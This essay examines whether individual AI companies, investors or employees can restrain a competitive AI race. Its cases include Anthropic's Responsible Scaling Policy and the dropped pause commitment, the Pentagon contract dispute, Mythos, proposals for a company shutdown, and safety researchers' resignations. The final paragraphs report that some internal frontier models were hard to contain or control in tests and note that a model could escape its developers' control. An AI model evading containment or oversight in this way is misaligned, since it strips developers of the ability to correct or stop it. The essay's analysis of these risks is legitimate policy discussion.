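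The trust is the more obvious candidate to block a decision, since its trustees choose most of the directors and have no shares to protect. Its power has no end date, though it can be amended. It would also face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board, since Anthropic's researchers could leave and rivals would gladly hire them.

### When one investor's money or vote could be decisive

An investor in an AI developer is most likely to make a difference before other investors arrive. Venture investors often obtain vetoes over the sale of a company or the issue of new shares. One who was hard to replace could also ask for a veto over a specific danger, such as training a model beyond what independent testers judge safe. Such a veto would resemble the contracts that Oehmke and Opp describe. It would have to bind later owners too, or it would disappear in the next funding round. A founder with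 several other offers would have no reason to accept this term, so the opportunity may last only a year or two.

A controlling or blocking vote can matter however old the company is, if it covers the dangerous decision and the people who disagree can't do the same work elsewhere. In 2023, OpenAI's board had a vote that covered the decision, but staff who disagreed could have continued their work elsewhere. The vote would matter more at a company whose work depended on something staff couldn't take with them, such as a scarce supply of chips.

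An investor can fund a safeguard without having a vote or a veto. From 1953 Katharine McCormick, a biologist who had married into a large industrial fortune, paid for most of the research behind the contraceptive pill, which the US government would not support and drug companies were afraid to take on. She spent about $2 million, and the FDA approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. No investor in AI has yet had comparable success. Brian Atkins's early money for MIRI didn't produce a Friendly AI, so a funder also has to pick a problem that somebody competent can solve. But it matters far less if someone else could replace the funder of a safeguard than if someone else could replace an investor who boycotts a developer. If another donor would have paid for the same safeguard, the world still gets it, and the first donor has only wasted money.

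## AI companies that tried to hold back alone

Investors and directors have struggled to restrain AI companies, but the founders of three leading ones said early on that they would be careful of their own accord. Each company's founders justified its existence with a version of the one-actor argument.

### A careful developer at the front

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century. Hassabis has said he imagined that when DeepMind's systems came close to human level, the company might pause improving them and study them in detail. To do that without being overtaken, DeepMind would have needed a large enough lead over other developers.

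Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave other people a reason to start a rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. To try to limit the danger of adding a competitor, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause.

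In 2021 former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. They argued that powerful AI was coming whatever they did, so it was better to have developers who cared about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. This is close to Altman's argument of 2015, though the other developers now included OpenAI. Each time somebody acted on this reasoning, the number of frontier developers grew. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams mean less safety, so a careful newcomer increases safety only if it improves its rivals' behaviour by more than its presence worsens it.

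The best-supported conclusion is that the newcomers sped up AI development. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the general public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's managers treated it as an emergency. They announced a competing chatbot in February 2023 and merged the company's two main AI laboratories in April.

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. ChatGPT then took the market that Claude might have had. By the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, it was no longer far ahead of what the public could already use. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the rush into chatbots by some months. OpenAI had also held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, for fear of misuse. Two computer scientists published a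 copy that August, and OpenAI released the original in November.

The newcomers also contributed to safety, though even this work could intensify the race. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. Developers across the industry adopted it because it makes models more helpful and less offensive, and it was one of the methods that made ChatGPT good enough to sell.

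It is hard to argue that either OpenAI or Anthropic slowed its rivals down, although no one can know how the decade would have gone without them, and Google might have released a chatbot before long anyway. Anthropic has a stronger case that it changed how its rivals behave, which it tried to do mainly through a written promise.

### The promise to pause

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. The policy tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to what a model could do. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in place against misuse and theft of the model. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not meet the next level's requirements in time.

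Anthropic (2026) has since explained how this was supposed to reduce the danger from other companies. It hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would adopt similar policies and governments would turn them into law. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would also use its test results to persuade others to act. It already expected that it could not meet the highest requirements alone, and counted on governments to be helping by then. The plan therefore depended on others following Anthropic's example before it became too hard to keep up.

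The policy partly worked. It pushed Anthropic's staff to develop filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic did. They say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

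Anthropic describes these laws as requiring developers to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing a plan is much easier for a developer than stopping, so the part of the example that spread furthest was also the easier part to follow.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. One of its stated reasons was that test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing does not prove that the risk is high, and a proper laboratory trial takes so long that more powerful models are available before it ends. A company that isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous will have trouble convincing its competitors of the danger.

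Another reason was that governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, so the help Anthropic had counted on had not arrived. Some of the future safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

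Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He did not think unilateral commitments made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first category includes its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, while protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will go beyond its basic commitments if other companies adopt stronger measures or if it has a clear lead. It will also try to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard works better and costs about the same.

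This resembles several race models, in which the front-runner can be cautious only when it is far ahead. In practice, the size of a lead is hard to measure. Anthropic can't see the models that its rivals use internally or are still training, and it judges for itself whether its lead is clear.

The company has revised the policy several times since, but has not restored the commitment to pause. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 followed on 26 May.

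Anthropic's pledge had always had an exception. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it was enough that another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore promised to hold back only as long as its rivals did too, but it let people believe it had promised more, and Williams and Freund fault it for not correcting them. Many people saw version 3.0 as a broken promise, and Williams and Freund report that some of them lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments.

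Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the false impression. He had pushed for the change for about a year and defends it as an improvement rather than a sad necessity. He says staff knew that under the old policy, declaring a model too capable could force the company to stop, which would hurt the company badly and do little good for anyone else. He doesn't think staff made unreasonable decisions, but he felt pressure to conclude that each model was below the threshold. He also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma that one company's restraint could resolve, because some developers close behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity.

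If he is right about those developers, there is almost no chance that everyone would copy a pause, so the race models give little support for pausing first. His argument is weaker on how to change this. Williams and Freund point out that if the danger can only be managed collectively, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for strong regulation.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also value the risk reports, which Anthropic must now publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. But they see the loss of a credible alarm as a drawback, because a company that stopped training would attract far more attention than one that published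 a report calling the risk unacceptable and then carried on. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The new policy faced its first serious test within a year. Version 3.0 has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of earlier progress into one. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. As Karnofsky reads the old policy, crossing the corresponding threshold would have required a pause or a drastic slowdown. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to pursue the nonbinding goals in its published safety plan.

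The same month, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This supports Williams and Freund's worry that the new reports rely too much on the company's own account. It also shows that an outsider with enough access can correct that account.

### The Pentagon finds another supplier

On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, an ultimatum. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls highly unusual contract language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable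 enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not foreseen the surveillance AI would make possible.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of the meeting on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had ever raised them or would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a risk to the military supply chain and cut it off from the government's partners. Or he might instead use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

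Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work the same day. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard a few days earlier.

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it shares both of Anthropic's red lines and that its contract protects them better. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics asked why the Pentagon would accept terms it had just rejected from Anthropic. The published wording suggests that the terms were not quite the same.

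| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military uses allowed | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No unconstrained monitoring, as defined by existing law; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, even with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human |
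| Means of enforcement | Contract only; Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude | Contract, plus OpenAI's own filters, cloud-only access and staff with security clearance |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms on surveillance are fairly close after the amendment of 2 March, though a ban on "intentional" surveillance leaves more room for argument. Their terms on weapons differ more, because Anthropic's ban applied regardless of Pentagon policy, while OpenAI's applies only where the law or that policy already requires human control. OpenAI replies that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only contract doesn't allow. It also says it can check for itself whether the military respects the limits, which Anthropic could not do.

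The Pentagon quickly replaced Anthropic, but some safeguards remained. Anthropic's refusal may even have helped OpenAI secure its extra wording on surveillance, since the dispute had drawn attention to the subject. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all developers and said that it opposed the designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had about as much support from rivals as a company setting an example could expect, yet the Pentagon still got a supplier that accepted "all lawful purposes".

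The courts have disagreed about the punishment. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August, district court judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

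On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions for ever. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

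On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted it would probably agree. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A government can replace a reluctant supplier and also shut that supplier out of its contractors' military work. If the ruling stands, the next supplier with doubts will know that voicing them can lead to the same exclusion.

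### Mythos and a lead used for defence

Anthropic was much harder to replace when it had something no other supplier could offer. On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after the ban, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei held what the company called productive talks with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos. Judge Lin cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

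Through Glasswing, Anthropic acted as a builder of safeguards. Once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, even with a careless company's AI, so the safeguard doesn't depend on other developers' cooperation. However, the software's owners have to install the repair.

The benefit also depends on how long the delay lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders repair a tenth of the remaining dangerous flaws each week. They would have repaired 61% after nine weeks and 96% after thirty. Anthropic kept models of this class from the general public for nine weeks, until it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

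It is unclear how long Anthropic could have waited. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend in its ability to exploit software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws less clear. Being seven months ahead of trend does not necessarily mean having a seven-month lead over rivals, since they can be ahead of trend too. By December, OpenAI and Google both had public models that ranked with Anthropic's among the strongest.

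Mythos is still the best example of a frontier developer using its lead to protect everyone. Anthropic did not need its rivals to agree and could resume selling after a couple of months, so the cost was bearable. The same approach would be harder with a danger that nobody knows how to fix, such as a model that can design a new plague, which a software update could not stop.

### Should one company shut down?

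*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum post from June 2026, proposes that any one of the leading developers should close permanently and announce that it does not want to build the thing that kills everyone. The author concedes that this probably wouldn't lead directly to good regulation or a general slowdown. But governments could not easily dismiss the danger as marketing if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had destroyed itself over it. The closure would also show other developers that somebody was willing to go first, and several of them say they would slow down if the others did.

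One commenter imagined a rival's chief executive announcing the next day that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, but that the rival had a new safety technique that let it continue, so people should invest in it. Customers and investors would move to the rival, and the race would continue without its most scrupulous participant. The post's author has only a partial answer to this objection from replacement. The author thinks that the companies' safety research does little to prevent an AI takeover, so the world would not lose much if it stopped. Alternatively, the company could stop building new models and spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money ran out.

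Another commenter expected the government to seize the company's models, chips and research for reasons of national security and give them to a better-connected competitor. A defender of the proposal thought the odds of this were about even, because officials might not understand what they were giving up and would struggle to assemble a team as good as the one that had just dissolved. The commenter replied that the military already considers the technology important, whatever officials think about superintelligence. Both agreed that much of the proposal's value would come from skilled researchers refusing to continue, because the state cannot seize their cooperation.

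The public could also misread the signal and say the company was making excuses because it knew it couldn't win. Several commenters thought this was a particular danger for Anthropic, since closing during its fight with the White House would look like surrender. One reply was to wait a few months for the dispute to fade from the news, but the government might still be trying to ruin the company then. Karnofsky expects that in the present political climate a company that paused would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that drops out loses influence over the others.

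Much of the disagreement is about how much safer the company makes the world. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the company carries on, and would fall to 10% if a shutdown led to effective regulation. The table shows how likely that regulation would have to be for a shutdown to be worthwhile.

| Risk if the shutdown changes nothing else | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 20% (the company made no difference) | Any chance at all |
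| 22% | 17% |
| 30% | 50% |

The author has a low opinion of company safety research, which puts them near the top of the table. People who work at Anthropic to make AI safer presumably place themselves nearer the bottom.

The author does not mind which company closes, but the choice affects both sides of this calculation. Closing the most reckless developer would remove the most danger directly, but it is the least likely to volunteer. If the most careful developer closed, that would send a sincere signal but remove the least danger. A commenter looked for a company that had closed because its product was harmful and found none, even in the tobacco industry.

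Milder versions might be easier to carry out. A company could stop training more capable models but keep selling its existing ones and have its researchers make them reliable. It would still have income and a voice in the debate, but it would gradually lose customers as rivals improved. The author also asks those who would support a shutdown under some circumstances, but not yet, to say what those circumstances are. Karnofsky has written a private document on when a pause would be justified. Until a company publishes such a document, outsiders can't tell whether the moment for a pause has passed.

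### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Employees can hold back even if their company does not. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, complaining publicly that products had taken priority over safety. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, a rival frontier developer. His move removed a critic from inside OpenAI and gave Anthropic a capable researcher, so it may not have slowed AI development.

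More recent departures came with starker warnings. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Unlike Rotblat, who left Los Alamos under a promise of silence, both men gave their reasons while their colleagues could still respond. Public attention to the danger rose sharply after Coxon's resignation.

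On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made the general case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether his advice reduces the danger depends on how many people follow it. If one safety researcher leaves, the company can hire another or do without, and the models arrive at about the same time. If most of the people the company needs left together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023 for a different reason, they could stop a project that its directors could not stop. But if only the most worried people leave, those who remain will be less inclined to object to a dangerous decision. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed. He puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considers current models low-risk.

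By late November, such worries had spread beyond departing employees. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

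A company gives up less by keeping a model internal than by not building it, because its researchers can still use the model to develop the next one. But that internal use also limits the safety benefit. Anthropic pointed out that a model is not safe merely because it stays inside the company. Someone could steal it, or it could escape its developers' control during their own research. Outsiders would also know less about it than about a model they could test, so rivals and governments might recognize the danger much later than the staff did.
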